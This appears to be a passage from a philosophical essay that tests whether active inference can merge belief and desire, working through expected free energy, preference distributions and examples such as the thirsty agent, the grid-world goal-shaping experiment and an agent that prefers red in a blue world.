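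In the argument that Junker and colleagues and Sun and Firestone report, the expectation has to be specific enough to guide behaviour. "I won't die of thirst" is too vague, but "I drink water when I'm thirsty" might work. To make the agent drink, this expectation has to withstand the evidence that the agent is thirsty and isn't drinking. If the agent then learns that the water is contaminated, it ought to change the expectation, but it can't if the expectation doesn't respond to evidence. The expectation therefore has to be unrevisable to explain action, but revisable to explain how agents learn what to pursue.

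An obvious repair is to add an exception, such as "I drink water when I'm thirsty, unless it is contaminated". Junker and colleagues explain why the agent couldn't learn such exceptions by ordinary Bayesian updating. Suppose it drank on 95 of the last 100 occasions when it was thirsty, and then is thirsty on 100 more without finding water. If it updates by counting, the proportion falls to 95 in 200, and the goal weakens when the agent needs it most. To avoid this, the agent would need a special rule, for almost every situation it might meet, about when to update and when not to. Sun and Firestone add that nobody is born knowing exceptions such as religious fasts. They also think that a prediction with enough exceptions would describe what a person does without explaining it.

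A Humean agent avoids this problem because, when it learns that the water is contaminated, it stops wanting that water but still wants to relieve its thirst. *Desire and Motivation in Predictive Processing* describes the usual assumption behind this, that there are two kinds of learning. Epistemic learning fits beliefs to the world, and value learning teaches an agent which actions are worth performing.

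Van de Cruys and colleagues reply that the generative model also contains expectations about when to act and when to update, and that agents can learn these. Here they only assert that the required rule exists, but they also mention a method that goes further, known in this literature as planning as inference or control as inference. The agent takes the favourable outcome as given and works out which actions would most probably have produced it. The expectation that resists evidence is then "I am hydrated and well", and "I drink this water" is a conclusion that depends on what the agent knows about the water. If it knows the water is contaminated, it no longer expects drinking it to lead to being well, so it looks for another source. The agent doesn't need a separate list of exceptions because it can derive them from its model of cause and effect.

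I think this answers the example of the water but not that of the hunger striker. She hasn't learned anything new about food, and she knows that eating would end her hunger. According to Van de Cruys and colleagues, her ideological expectations have gained more precision than her bodily ones. But precision is supposed to reflect reliability, and her body's signals of hunger are as reliable as they were before the strike. Perhaps she has become more confident that she will go without food, but only because she has decided to. The cause has come to matter more to her. If that can raise precision, then precision measures importance as well as reliability, and an importance that doesn't depend on evidence is hard to tell apart from the strength of a desire.

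In *Born to act*, Krupnik (2025) proposes another source for this precision while still arguing that the dichotomy between belief and desire is unnecessary. He defines desire as an inference that begins with the agent's general emotional state and ends with the precision of particular plans. This could explain why the striker's plans change while her evidence about food does not. A Humean could accept much of the proposal and say that the emotional state supplies the motivation.

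### Watching one's own hand

The account of reaching requires the brain to discount the evidence that the hand hasn't moved. Yon and colleagues object that people can act and monitor their actions at the same time. People who are guiding a reach by sight correct it mid-movement if something unexpectedly disturbs it. An agent that suspended perception of its hand until the hand arrived couldn't make these corrections.

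The same happens in speech. *Active inference and speech motor control* (Bradshaw, Press and Davis, 2026) describes experiments in which people hear their own voice altered almost as they speak. Someone saying "head" might hear something closer to "had". Speakers adjust the ongoing movement to compensate, so they must be comparing what they hear with what they meant to say.

Proponents of active inference recognised the difficulty early on. Brown, Adams and colleagues (2013), in *Active inference, sensory attenuation and illusions*, describe a conflict between acting, which requires predictions to override the senses, and perceiving, which requires attention to them. There are several ways to reduce the conflict:

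- The discounting is only partial. Wiese notes that people who press with their own finger misjudge the force but still feel it.
- It is also temporary. *Enacting Proprioceptive Predictions in the Rubber Hand Illusion* describes it as a brief shift in weight that lets the prediction start and drive the movement.
- The prediction can cover the whole path of the movement as well as its end, as *Reflections on agranular architecture* says it does. If the brain predicts a position only 1 cm ahead of the hand at each moment, it never has to ignore an error of 10 cm.
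- The agent can discount the felt position of the hand and rely on sight. Limanowski and colleagues report that people can deliberately change how much weight they give to the seen and felt positions of their body, according to which matters for the task.

Relying on sight is the most promising of these, because it would let a person see where the hand is while proprioceptive predictions move it. But it works only if the agent has more than one state. Suppose the agent has a single estimate of the hand's position, with the prior at 10 cm and the precisions of 9 and 1 as before, and something knocks the hand back to 3 cm. The estimate is 9.3 cm, so the agent barely registers the knock. Now add sight, with a precision of 40:

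```
without sight:  (9 × 10 + 1 × 3) / 10            = 9.3 cm
with sight:     (9 × 10 + 1 × 3 + 40 × 3) / 50   ≈ 4.3 cm
```

With sight, the agent estimates its hand's position much more accurately. But the gap between the estimate and the hand's actual position drives the reflexes, and it has shrunk from 6.3 cm to about 1.3 cm, so the same prior now pulls the hand a fifth as hard. If an agent has only one estimate, improving its perception weakens the goal's pull on its hand.

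To avoid this trade-off, the agent needs one state that sight can correct and another that keeps driving the hand. Bradshaw and colleagues compare active inference with state feedback control, a model of speech that separates the two. It keeps an estimate of the current state of the lips, tongue and jaw apart from the desired state, and computes motor commands from the difference. In their active-inference account, an error in what the speaker hears changes the proprioceptive predictions, which reflexes then fulfil, so hearing and muscle control can play different roles within a single model.

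This seems a good defence of active inference as a theory of movement, but a weaker defence of merging belief and desire. Yon and colleagues accept that some levels of the brain's hierarchy may not distinguish belief-like from desire-like states, and deny only that the distinction is missing at every level. If people correct their movements by comparing an estimate of what is happening with a prediction of what should be happening, the estimate and the prediction differ roughly as Yon and colleagues require, even if the brain uses prediction errors to handle both.

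### Whether optimism presupposes desire

In discussing the Homeostatic Room, Sun and Firestone accuse the theory of using desires to fill in its predictions. They base this on the word "optimistic", which roughly means predicting that what one wants to happen will happen, so optimistic predictions seem to presuppose desires. They also argue that defining "favourable" as what helped our ancestors survive wouldn't solve the problem, because an ascetic doesn't follow her evolved drives.

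A defender can answer that "optimistic" is the theorist's word and that nothing in the agent needs to represent an outcome as favourable. The agent has some very precise expectations, which it acquired through inheritance, habit or other people's influence. An observer calls them optimistic because they usually concern things that are good for the agent. Sun and Firestone complain that the theory ends up with all the desires we already knew about. But if the theory had successfully reduced desires to predictions, we would expect those desires to remain, just as hot objects remain when heat is reduced to the motion of molecules.

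I find this convincing as a reply to the claim that the theory is circular by definition. But researchers still have to identify which expectations are precise without first asking what the agent wants, and they haven't always done so. Junker and colleagues describe a 2009 simulation by Friston and colleagues in which the agent first watched the correct sequence of actions without being able to intervene. It learned to expect that sequence, and once it could act, it made its observations match. The expectation came from ordinary learning, but the agent learned to expect success because the researchers had chosen to show it success. If they had shown it failure, the same procedure would have produced an agent that tried to fail.

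Animals usually have no one to select their experience, and habit is a poor substitute. A person who has bitten their nails for twenty years has done so thousands of times, so their expectation of biting them should be very precise. They may still want to stop. By Van de Cruys and colleagues' list of sources, the habit should count as a goal. The defender can say that the wish to stop is another precise expectation, perhaps learned from parents, and that the two compete. But the person would describe only stopping as something they want, and precision doesn't explain the difference.

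### Expecting to drink too much

The nail-biter expects something they would like to prove wrong. Sun and Firestone argue that such cases are common and that active inference predicts the opposite of what people do in them. In their example, someone going out for the evening knows from experience that they will probably drink too much, so they ask friends to keep an eye on them and take less cash. On the belief-desire account, they believe that they will drink too much and want not to. If predictions drive action, this expectation should make them drink more, and their friends, who now expect it as well, should encourage them. Likewise, anyone who expects a stock-market crash should help to cause it, and a voter who expects their candidate to lose should campaign for the opponent.

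Sun and Firestone consider two replies. One is that people don't know their own predictions, so the person who claims to expect a drunken evening really expects a sober one. They find this degree of self-ignorance implausible. The other is that the prediction has the form "either I'll drink too much or I'll do something to prevent it". They object that it would be hard to say which alternatives belong in such a prediction, and that this reply doesn't fit the stock-market case, where people often do nothing.

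The physiology of movement suggests a better reply. Only proprioceptive predictions engage reflexes directly. *Reflections on agranular architecture* contrasts them with perceptual predictions, which change to accommodate errors. A forecast of a market crash is not a prediction about the forecaster's muscles, so it cannot directly cause movement. Van de Cruys and colleagues use the same contrast to discuss how the brain decides between acting and updating.

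This removes the absurd implication that every forecast drives action, but it doesn't yet explain why some do. The expectation of being well fed isn't about muscles either, and it moves an animal only because the brain converts it into predictions about walking, grasping and chewing. An investor's brain could likewise convert the expectation of a crash into predictions about selling shares. If it doesn't, something other than the content of the forecast must explain why.

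Not all proprioceptive forecasts are intentions, either. Someone who expects to flinch at an injection may try hard to keep still. Active inference can also use precision to explain this case. Wiese explains that proprioceptive errors move the muscles only if they have high precision at the periphery, which is how a person can imagine a movement without making it. The brain could treat the expected flinch in the same way. But then two predictions with the same content can have opposite roles, and the difference between them is close to the Humean one between expecting to flinch and wanting to.

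Control as inference offers the best reply to the drinking case. Suppose the person has a 20% chance of staying sober if they take no precautions and an 80% chance if they leave their cash at home. They begin with no preference between the two plans. If they take a sober evening as given, Bayes' rule favours leaving the cash at home:

```
p(leave cash | sober) = (0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8
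```

In this calculation, the agent takes the precaution because of its pessimistic forecast that it would otherwise be unlikely to stay sober. This result matches what people do, and the agent can reach it without being ignorant about itself or considering a long list of alternatives.

However, this calculation uses "I will be sober" as an assumption from which to choose a plan, not as a forecast. Even if the person is certain to leave the cash at home, the chance of staying sober under their own model is only 80%. An optimistic prior of 95% would contradict that model, because a single probability distribution can't contain both figures for the same evening. Treating sobriety as an assumption avoids the contradiction and leaves the 20% and the 80% as the person's estimates of what each plan would lead to. Evidence should be able to change these estimates, because the person needs accurate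 ones to choose well. It shouldn't change the assumption in the same way, because a run of drunken evenings would then give the person less reason to leave the cash at home.

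## Goals as a separate distribution over preferred outcomes

In the drinking example, the person has to update their forecasts in response to evidence but keep the assumption of a sober evening fixed. Active-inference models can allow for this by putting the two in different distributions. The predictive distribution, q(o | plan), represents what the agent expects to observe if it carries out a plan. The preference distribution, C(o), represents which observations it favours. *Active inference and epistemic value* (Friston, Rigoli and colleagues, 2015) introduced expected free energy, written G, to compare them. The agent favours plans with a low G, roughly those whose predicted observations resemble the preferred ones.

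### The parts of the model

These models usually divide time into steps and the world into a finite number of states. *Working memory, attention, and salience in active inference* sets out their standard parts, each of which is a table of probabilities:

- A gives the probability of each observation in each hidden state.
- B gives the probability of moving from one state to another under each action.
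- C gives what the paper calls "prior beliefs about outcomes", which serve as the agent's preferences.
- D gives the probability of each state at the start.

A contains the thirsty agent's likelihoods: 90% of the time, its mouth is moist when its body is hydrated and dry when its body is dehydrated. D contains its prior probability of 0.2 for dehydration. B might give drinking an 80% chance of leaving the body hydrated, and C, the distribution over preferred outcomes, might assign 0.9 to a moist mouth and 0.1 to a dry one.

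To evaluate a plan, the agent starts from its current guess about the hidden state and applies B once for each action. This gives q(s | plan), the states it expects to reach. It then applies A to get q(o | plan). A, B and D can be wrong about the world, and the agent can correct them from experience. The forecast doesn't use C, so in the basic scheme a failed forecast gives the agent no reason to change C.

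The letter C stands for the distribution itself in some papers and for its logarithm in others, such as *Free-energy minimization in joint agent-environment systems*. Here C(o) is always the distribution.

### Risk and ambiguity

One standard definition of expected free energy is:

```
G(plan) = KL[q(o|plan) ‖ C(o)] + E[H(p(o|s))]
```

The first term, risk, measures how far the predicted observations are from the preferred ones. The second term, ambiguity, measures how unpredictable the observations would be even if the agent knew the hidden state. H(p(o|s)) is the entropy, or average surprise, of the observations in a given state, and E averages this over the states the plan is expected to reach. Ambiguity is 0.33 if the feeling in the mouth matches the body's state 90% of the time, and 0.69 if the mouth is numb and feels dry half the time in either state.

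The same quantity has another form, which shows why an agent that minimises it will look for information. Writing out the KL divergence gives:

```
G = E[ln q(o|plan)] − E[ln C(o)] + E[H(p(o|s))]
  = −E[ln C(o)] − ( H[q(o|plan)] − E[H(p(o|s))] )
```

The bracket is the agent's uncertainty about what it will observe, minus the uncertainty that would remain if it knew the hidden state. This difference, called the information gain or epistemic value, is how much the agent expects to learn about the state from its observations. It equals the expected KL divergence of the agent's beliefs about the state after an observation from its beliefs before it. The average of ln C(o) is the pragmatic or extrinsic value, which is high when the agent expects to observe what it prefers.

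In the thirsty agent's case, drinking gives a 0.8 chance of being hydrated, so the chance of a moist mouth is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. Both forms give the same score:

```
risk + ambiguity:                           0.10 + 0.33 = 0.43
−(pragmatic value) − information gain:      0.68 − 0.25 = 0.43
```

*An active inference theory of wine tasting and expertise* describes a taster deciding whether to swirl the glass and sniff again. Doing so might bring out aromas she likes and might tell her more about the wine, and both lower G.

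### Utilities as log probabilities

A modeller can turn utilities into preferences by making C(o) proportional to exp(U(o)), where U(o) is the utility of an observation. The log of C is then the utility plus a constant. *Meta-control of the exploration-exploitation dilemma emerges from probabilistic inference* specifies its agent's preferences this way. If water is worth 2.2 more than thirst, C favours water by exp(2.2), or about nine to one, which gives probabilities of about 0.9 and 0.1.

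Adding the same amount to every utility leaves C unchanged, as it should. But doubling the utility gap between water and thirst changes the ratio of their probabilities from 9:1 to 81:1. In decision theory, doubling all the utilities doesn't change which option is best. Here it makes C more concentrated, which can change how the agent ranks its plans.

The agent chooses each plan with a probability proportional to exp(−γG). A higher precision, γ, makes the agent more likely to choose the plan with the lowest score, G. Some summaries omit the minus sign, which would make the agent favour its worst plans.

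Suppose now that the agent directly observes whether it has water or is thirsty. There is then no ambiguity, and G is just the risk. C gives water 0.9 and thirst 0.1. Fetching yields water with probability 0.8, and staying put yields it with probability 0.1. With γ = 1:

```
G(fetch) = 0.8 ln(0.8/0.9) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.1) ≈ 0.04
G(stay)  = 0.1 ln(0.1/0.9) + 0.9 ln(0.9/0.1) ≈ 1.76

p(fetch) = exp(−0.04) / (exp(−0.04) + exp(−1.76)) ≈ 0.85
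```

The agent fetches water about 85% of the time. This rises to 97% with γ = 2, and with γ = 8, the value in *Meta-control*, the agent would stay put about once in 900,000 choices. Without the minus sign, it would fetch water only 15% of the time.

With separate preferences, learning that water is scarce no longer takes away the agent's reason to drink. Suppose a drought cuts the chance of getting water to 30% if the agent goes to fetch it and 1% if it stays. The two scores rise to 1.03 and 2.22, and the agent still chooses to fetch water 77% of the time. It correctly expects to find water less often, but its preferences haven't changed.

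A separate preference distribution also leads the agent to leave the dark room. Suppose C uses the percentages from the person's model in the earlier example, 4% for darkness and 24% for each of four street scenes, and the agent sees each scene clearly. Staying in the dark scores −ln 0.04, or 3.22. Going out to the street, where the four scenes are equally likely, scores ln(0.25/0.24), or 0.04. The agent therefore leaves 96% of the time. This holds however long it has been locked in, because counting hours of darkness changes its forecasts but not C.

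If every hidden state looks equally black, the observation is perfectly predictable, so the ambiguity term is zero and does not count against staying. The information gain is also zero, but that only means the agent gets no credit for staying. Most of the difference between the two scores comes from the low value of darkness under C.

### Matching instead of maximising

Risk is lowest when the predicted observations match C, and this has an odd consequence. Suppose the thirsty agent can choose between certain water and a gamble with a 90% chance of water and a 10% chance of thirst:

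```
G(certain water)        = ln(1/0.9)                           ≈ 0.105
G(90% chance of water)  = 0.9 ln(0.9/0.9) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.1)   = 0
```

The gamble has the better score, and with γ = 1 the agent takes it 53% of the time. Raising γ makes this worse, because the agent then follows its scores more closely, and at γ = 10 it gambles 74% of the time. Any chance of water between about 74% and 100% scores better than certain water, so the agent even prefers its original trip, which has an 80% chance of water, to a guaranteed drink.

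An agent that maximised expected utility would take the certain water, since the gamble can only give it water or something worse. The other form of G shows why this agent doesn't. On pragmatic value alone, certain water is better, adding 0.105 to G compared with 0.325 for the gamble. But the gamble also has an information gain of 0.325, because the agent will find out whether it got water, and subtracting this brings the gamble's total to zero.

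When an agent is uncertain about a fixed fact, such as which of two wells is full, minimizing expected free energy makes it explore until it has nothing left to learn and then pursue what it prefers. This is often given as a general description of expected free energy, but it doesn't fit the gamble, where the agent can't predict the outcome even though it knows the odds. Each new gamble gives the agent something to find out, although knowing the outcome is of no further use.

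Da Costa, Sajid and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference*, give the most direct answer to when such agents maximise reward. They make C proportional to exp(βR), where R is the reward and β is what they describe as how motivated the agent is to reach the most rewarding states. As β grows, C concentrates on those states. They prove that in the limit, the plans with the lowest expected free energy also have the highest expected reward. Among equally rewarding plans, the agent picks the one that leaves its future states most uncertain, which they describe as keeping its options open.

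In the water example, if C gives water a probability of 0.99, certain water scores 0.01 and the 90% gamble scores 0.14, so the agent now prefers certain water. But a 99% chance of water scores zero, which is better still. For any finite β, the agent prefers some gamble to certain water, though that gamble gets closer to certainty as β rises.

A modeller also can't give thirst a preferred probability of zero, because every plan with any chance of thirst would have an infinite score. The agent then couldn't rank a plan with an 80% chance of water above one with a 10% chance. Da Costa and colleagues' result avoids this problem because it concerns the limit of the agent's choices as β grows.

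The result also requires that the agent know the rewards and how its actions change the world, and that its inferences about hidden states be exact. Even then, the standard scheme is guaranteed to maximise reward only when the agent plans one step ahead, because the scheme evaluates fixed sequences of actions, including later actions that the agent would not choose once it saw where it was.

Suppose an agent looking for water can either walk to a spring that runs 70% of the time or take a ferry that lands on the east or west bank of a river with equal chance. There is water to the left of the east landing and to the right of the west one. The plans "take the ferry, then go left" and "take the ferry, then go right" each succeed half the time, so the standard agent walks to the spring. But an agent that takes the ferry and sees where it lands before choosing a direction always finds water.

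The remedy is a recursive version called sophisticated inference. The agent works out what it would do in each situation at the last step, uses that to decide what it would do at the step before, and so on back to the present. Da Costa and colleagues prove that, in the same limit, sophisticated inference maximises reward over any finite number of steps, because it coincides with backward induction, the standard method for such problems.

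But maximising reward may not be the right standard. Da Costa and colleagues point out that people in experiments don't purely maximise reward. They also explore, sometimes at random and sometimes to learn something in particular, and they keep their options open. As in the exploration reply to the dark room, what they learn now also tends to be useful later. This is a good defence of the information term in general, but it doesn't apply to the gamble, which teaches the agent nothing it can use later.

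They also say that minimising risk without ambiguity leads to risk-averse decisions, but in the water example the agent chooses a gamble. Ordinary risk-seekers accept a chance of a bad outcome for the sake of a better prize, whereas the best outcome of this gamble is the water that the agent could have had for certain.

Ortega and Braun (2015), in *What is epistemic value in free energy models of learning and acting?*, suggest that the information terms can instead be read as the resources needed to process information. An agent with limited resources may have to work harder to bring about one particular outcome than to let outcomes vary. On this view, the agent accepts the 90% chance because making sure of the water would take more effort than it is worth. This makes sense if the remaining 10% is hard to remove. But if a tap gives water for certain and a slot machine gives it 90% of the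 time, the tap takes no more effort to use, and the formula still ranks the slot machine higher.

Matching a distribution is right for some goals. If someone wants fish one day in five, a plan that gives them fish every day is worse than one that matches that frequency. But C represents this kind of goal and a strong preference in the same way. A value of 0.9 for water could mean that water is much better than thirst, or that the ideal is to be thirsty a tenth of the time. Expected free energy uses the second meaning, while the rule that turns utilities into probabilities assumes the first.

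### Preferences and the marginal likelihood

The notation in this literature has made it harder to tell whether C is separate from the agent's forecasts. *Generalised free energy and active inference* uses P(o, s), the same symbol as for the generative model, where preferences enter the definition of G. *Active Inference, epistemic value, and vicarious trial and error* writes extrinsic value as the average of ln P(o|m), where m is the agent's model.

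P(o|m) usually denotes the marginal likelihood, the total probability of an observation under the model, such as the thirsty agent's 0.26 for a dry mouth. If the formula is taken literally, the agent favours a dry mouth exactly as much as it expects one, which would bring back the problem of the desert.

In *Reframing the Expected Free Energy*, Champion, Bowman and colleagues insist that an agent's preferences, which they write as P(o;C), are not the marginal likelihood, although some earlier papers equate the two. One paper they quote compares the agent to a "crooked scientist" who designs experiments to confirm prior beliefs, and says that the agent's preference is the same as the evidence for its model. Champion and colleagues instead keep the preferences outside the generative model, so they use two distributions, a forecast of what will happen and a target that the agent wants to reach.

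They also prove that running the two together can do real damage to the theory. Suppose the forecast and the target share the same likelihood, p(o|s), which is a common assumption. Suppose they also share the same posterior, p(s|o), as some older derivations seem to require. By Bayes' rule:

```
forecast:  p(s|o) = p(o|s) p(s)   / p(o)
target:    p(s|o) = p(o|s) p(s|C) / p(o|C)
```

The left-hand sides are equal and the likelihoods cancel, so p(s) is a constant multiple of p(s|C). Both must sum to one, so they are the same distribution. The agent's preferences over states would then have to equal its prior expectations. The thirsty agent, which begins by expecting to be hydrated with probability 0.8, would have to prefer being hydrated with exactly that strength. Champion and colleagues think this problem affects only older presentations, and they don't find it in the 2022 textbook by Parr,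 Pezzulo and Friston.

The notation is not entirely settled, though. *Agentic Finance*, a recent paper on simulated investors, first defines G with a generative model that specifies how observations arise from hidden states. It then splits G into two parts, with the preferences P(o|C) in the pragmatic term. The first formula alone would lead a reader to equate the investor's goals with its forecasts.

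In a derivation of expected free energy from physics, Friston and others define the target as a system's steady state, meaning the distribution of conditions it settles into. Champion and colleagues allow that the target and the marginal likelihood might be equal if an agent were in its steady state. But agents are not always in a steady state. For example, a dehydrated animal far from water is not, and that is when it most needs its preferences to differ from its forecasts.

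#### When preferences are impossible

The literature contains four formulas for expected free energy. The two above use preferences over observations, and the other two use preferences over hidden states. One replaces the risk over observations with a risk over states, KL[q(s|plan) ‖ C(s)], and the other rearranges this into an entropy and an "expected energy". Champion and colleagues tried to derive all four from a single definition.

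They succeeded when they started from risk over observations plus ambiguity, but only by assuming that the forecast and the target share table A. This assumption rules out some preferences. If the target has to contain preferences over both states and observations, the preferred observations must be the ones that the preferred states would produce. In their example, one observation has a probability of 0.6 in one state and 0.4 in the other, so no mixture of the two states can give it a probability above 0.6. If the modeller gives it a preference of 0.8, the preferences for the states would have to be 2 and −1, which can't be probabilities.

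The thirsty agent has the same problem. Even a body that is always hydrated has a moist mouth only 90% of the time, so this derivation cannot produce a preference of 0.95 for a moist mouth. Yet the preference makes sense, since wanting never to have a dry mouth is not a mistake in probability.

According to Champion and colleagues, the restriction applies only when a model uses preferences over both observations and states, or when a modeller relies on the proof that connects the formulas. An agent that uses only one kind of preference can plan without difficulty. The restriction also disappears if each state produces its own unique observation.

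They leave open whether agents behave differently when they use risk over states instead of risk over observations. They can, even when the two sets of preferences are compatible. Suppose the thirsty agent gives a preference of 0.9 to being hydrated, which by table A implies a preference of 0.82 for a moist mouth. One plan makes it hydrated for certain and the other does so with probability 0.75:

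| Plan | Risk over states | Risk over observations |
|---|---|---|
| Hydrated for certain | 0.105 | 0.025 |
| Hydrated with probability 0.75 | 0.092 | 0.042 |

The ambiguity is 0.33 in every case, so it doesn't affect the choice of plan. An agent that uses risk over states favours the uncertain plan, while one that uses risk over observations favours the certain plan. Two models described as minimising expected free energy can therefore favour different plans, even with the same beliefs and corresponding preferences.

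Neither definition is clearly better. Champion and colleagues find a justification in the literature for the version with risk over states, which starts from the assumption that the agent will reach its preferred states. They find only intuitive appeal to support the version with risk over observations, the one that yields all four formulas. Preferences over states are mathematically safer but hard to specify in deep learning models, because the system learns its own representation of the states, which a human may not be able to interpret.

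### Soft goals, hard goals and goal shaping

Whichever way C enters the formula, somebody has to choose its values. Torresan, Kanai and Baltieri (2025) say in *Prior preferences in active inference agents* that researchers have paid hardly any attention to how to do this. Their paper compares four kinds of preference in a simple navigation task.

The agents move around a grid of nine tiles, starting in the top left corner and aiming for the bottom right. They can see which tile they are on, but they have to learn what each action does. An episode has five time steps, which allows four moves, so there are 256 possible plans, of which only six reach the goal. Torresan, Kanai and Baltieri trained ten agents of each kind for 200 episodes.

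A hard goal puts almost all the preference on one tile. A soft goal spreads it over several tiles, with more on those closer to the goal. With goal shaping, the agent has a different C for each time step, and together these mark out a route. Without it, the agent uses the same C at every step, which favours the final goal.

| | With goal shaping | Without goal shaping |
|---|---|---|
| Hard goals | All ten agents succeed in every episode from the eighth onwards | At the goal 14.2% of the time over the experiment |
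| Soft goals | Slower to learn, with some failures even after the main learning phase | At the goal 15% of the time over the experiment |

Goal shaping made much more difference than whether goals were hard or soft. Without it, both kinds of agent improved at first, did far worse around episode 50, and then recovered, with at least 60% of them succeeding in most later episodes. Soft goals had a small advantage without shaping, but this result comes from ten agents of each kind on one tiny grid, so it may not mean much.

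The shaped agents succeeded but learned less about their surroundings. They found one route and kept to it, whereas the unshaped agents eventually discovered all six. Torresan and colleagues suggest that the unshaped agents might therefore cope better if something blocked a path, though the experiment didn't test this.

At some points in training, the unshaped agents gave better scores to plans that fail than to plans that succeed. Torresan and colleagues trace this to the risk term. An agent that has rarely tried a plan is uncertain where the plan leads, so it spreads its predictions over many tiles. A spread-out prediction is closer in KL divergence to a hard goal than a confident prediction of the wrong tile is.

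Some illustrative numbers show how large this effect can be. Suppose C gives the goal tile 0.92 and each of the other eight tiles 0.01. A confident prediction of any wrong tile has a risk of 4.61, and a confident prediction of the goal has a risk of 0.08. A prediction spread evenly over all nine tiles has a risk of 1.91. Now add up the risk over four moves:

```
known route to the goal:  4.61 + 4.61 + 4.61 + 0.08 ≈ 13.9
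plan never tried:         1.91 + 1.91 + 1.91 + 1.91 ≈ 7.6
```

The known route scores worse because the agent is certain that it will be on the wrong tile for the first three steps. The same preference for uncertain outcomes led the thirsty agent to gamble, but here the uncertainty comes from the agent's ignorance, so acting on the preference can be useful. The agent tries the unfamiliar plan, learns where it leads and stops overrating it. Torresan and colleagues call this an implicit drive to explore, in addition to the explicit terms in G that reward learning how the world works. Goal shaping removes the known route's disadvantage by making each tile on it the preferred one at the step when the agent is due to reach it.

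Two features of the design kept the unshaped agents from failing altogether. First, because the agents have no record of their past actions and must infer which plan they have been following, they also weigh each plan by its variational free energy, which made unfamiliar plans less probable. Second, they add up the probabilities of all the plans that recommend each next move, rather than following the single most probable plan. The six successful plans consist only of moves to the right and down, so those moves usually had the highest totals.

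*As One and Many* says that the precision of C controls the balance between seeking information and seeking preferred observations. The grid experiment suggests that precision is not the only factor, since the timing of the preferences mattered more than how concentrated they were. The experiment also shows that much of an agent's success can come from its designer. The agents with hard, shaped goals did best because their preferences already specified the solution tile by tile.

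Torresan and colleagues conclude that minimising free energy doesn't by itself produce goal-directed behaviour, and that someone also has to specify C. They compare specifying C to designing a reward function in reinforcement learning, with hard goals corresponding to sparse rewards and goal shaping to reward shaping. Larger active-inference systems often make the connection explicit by including the reward among the agent's observations and giving high rewards a high preference. These systems still use reward, expressed as a probability, although proponents have often presented active inference as a way to do without it.

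## Whether a preference distribution is a belief or a desire

Choosing the values of C is much like designing a reward function, yet the people who build active-inference models usually call C a set of prior beliefs. If they are right, even an agent with separate preferences has only one basic kind of state. Their argument is short:

1. An agent's preferences are prior probabilities over observations.
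2. Prior probabilities are beliefs.
3. So an agent's preferences are beliefs.

The first premise holds by definition, because modellers write C as a probability distribution. Proponents often state the conclusion plainly too. Junker and colleagues quote the 2015 paper that introduced expected free energy, where Friston and his co-authors describe preferred outcomes as "simply outcomes one expects, a priori, to be realized through behavior". They also quote the 2022 textbook by Parr, Pezzulo and Friston, who reduce preferring a plan to having a belief about what one will do and encounter. Parr, Pezzulo and Friston acknowledge that this looks strange to anyone trained in reinforcement learning, which separates value from belief.

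### Two meanings of "belief"

The second premise is true in the mathematical sense of "belief", which covers any probability distribution. It is doubtful in the ordinary sense, in which someone who keeps a belief despite good evidence against it has made a mistake. Friston, Salvatori and colleagues (2023), in *Active Inference and Intentional Behaviour*, call preferred outcomes prior beliefs, but they say that "belief" has a "precise, if narrow" mathematical meaning in their framework. They leave open whether the mathematics could account for beliefs in the ordinary sense.

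If "belief" has its mathematical sense throughout, the argument is sound, but it shows only that preferences have the form of a probability distribution. A Humean can accept that, because things with the same form can have different roles. A household's budget and its bank statement both list sums in the same currency, but when they disagree, the household changes its spending or its budget, not the statement. The argument contradicts the Humean theory only if "belief" has its ordinary sense, and the mathematics doesn't support the second premise in that sense.

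Junker and colleagues argue that a probability distribution gets its direction of fit from how the rest of the agent uses it. To tell whether C is a belief or a desire, one can therefore ask whether it sets the standard for choosing plans, whether it can vary while the agent's beliefs stay the same, and whether it is wrong when the world differs from it.

### An agent that prefers red in a blue world

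Junker and colleagues imagine an agent whose preference distribution, C, favours seeing red over seeing blue. The agent does not at first know where either colour is, and when it explores, it finds only blue. It correctly learns to expect blue, but its C still favours red.

To see how C affects its choices, suppose that C gives red 0.9 and blue 0.1, and that the agent sees colours clearly, so there is no ambiguity. It expects blue 99% of the time in the rooms it knows. There is one door it hasn't opened, and it thinks red and blue are equally likely behind it. A second agent has the same expectations but the opposite preferences. Their expected free energies are:

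| | Stay in a known room | Open the door |
|---|---|---|
| Agent that favours red | 2.22 | 0.51 |
| Agent that favours blue | 0.07 | 0.51 |

The agents agree about what each plan would lead to, but the first tends to open the door and the second tends to stay. Only C differs between them, so C is the standard by which they choose.

The example also shows that C and the agent's beliefs can vary independently. The first agent's beliefs changed during its exploration while its C did not, and the two agents differ in C but not in their beliefs. (Lewis's claim that any values can go with any credences is slightly too strong for some versions of the mathematics, since Champion and colleagues found that preferences over both states and observations have to be compatible.)

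Independence alone doesn't show that C is a desire, however. The agent can also revise its table of observations, A, without revising its table of transitions, B, and both of those hold beliefs. C's independence is stronger evidence because C and the forecast are both about the colours the agent will see. If both were ordinary beliefs, the agent would contradict itself by believing that it will probably see red and also that it will almost certainly see blue. But an agent can expect blue and prefer red without contradiction.

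The remaining test is whether C is at fault when the agent doesn't observe what it prefers. In standard models, nothing revises C when this happens. That doesn't settle the matter, because a designer could also stop the agent from revising A, and A could still be wrong. A person can also hold a belief that no observation would change, such as the belief that 2 + 2 = 4.

It is better to apply the test by asking what goes wrong in each case. If A wrongly implies that a room looks red, an agent that prefers red will go there and see blue, so the error makes it fail by its own standard. If C favours red in a world that is entirely blue, the agent is unlucky but hasn't misjudged anything. Changing C to favour blue would bring its scores close to zero without altering anything it sees, which might leave it better off but would not correct a mistake.

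C therefore passes all three tests, and Junker and colleagues conclude that it has all the functional characteristics of a desire. They understand desires broadly, so C could represent a craving for food, a chess player's liking for certain positions or a moral judgement about an action.

The tests show that C functions as a desire when the agent chooses plans, which is enough to refute the claim that these models contain only beliefs. They don't show that the agent wants anything, because a thermostat's set point would pass them too, and few people would say that a thermostat wants a warm room. C is also an odd desire, because an agent that tries to match it may risk going without water it could have had for certain.

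### Beliefs about oneself

A defender of the merger can say that C is a belief about what an agent of a certain kind can expect to see, a suggestion that Junker and colleagues consider. This avoids the contradiction, because a stranded fish can be right that fish live in water, and an agent in a blue world might be right that agents of its kind usually see red.

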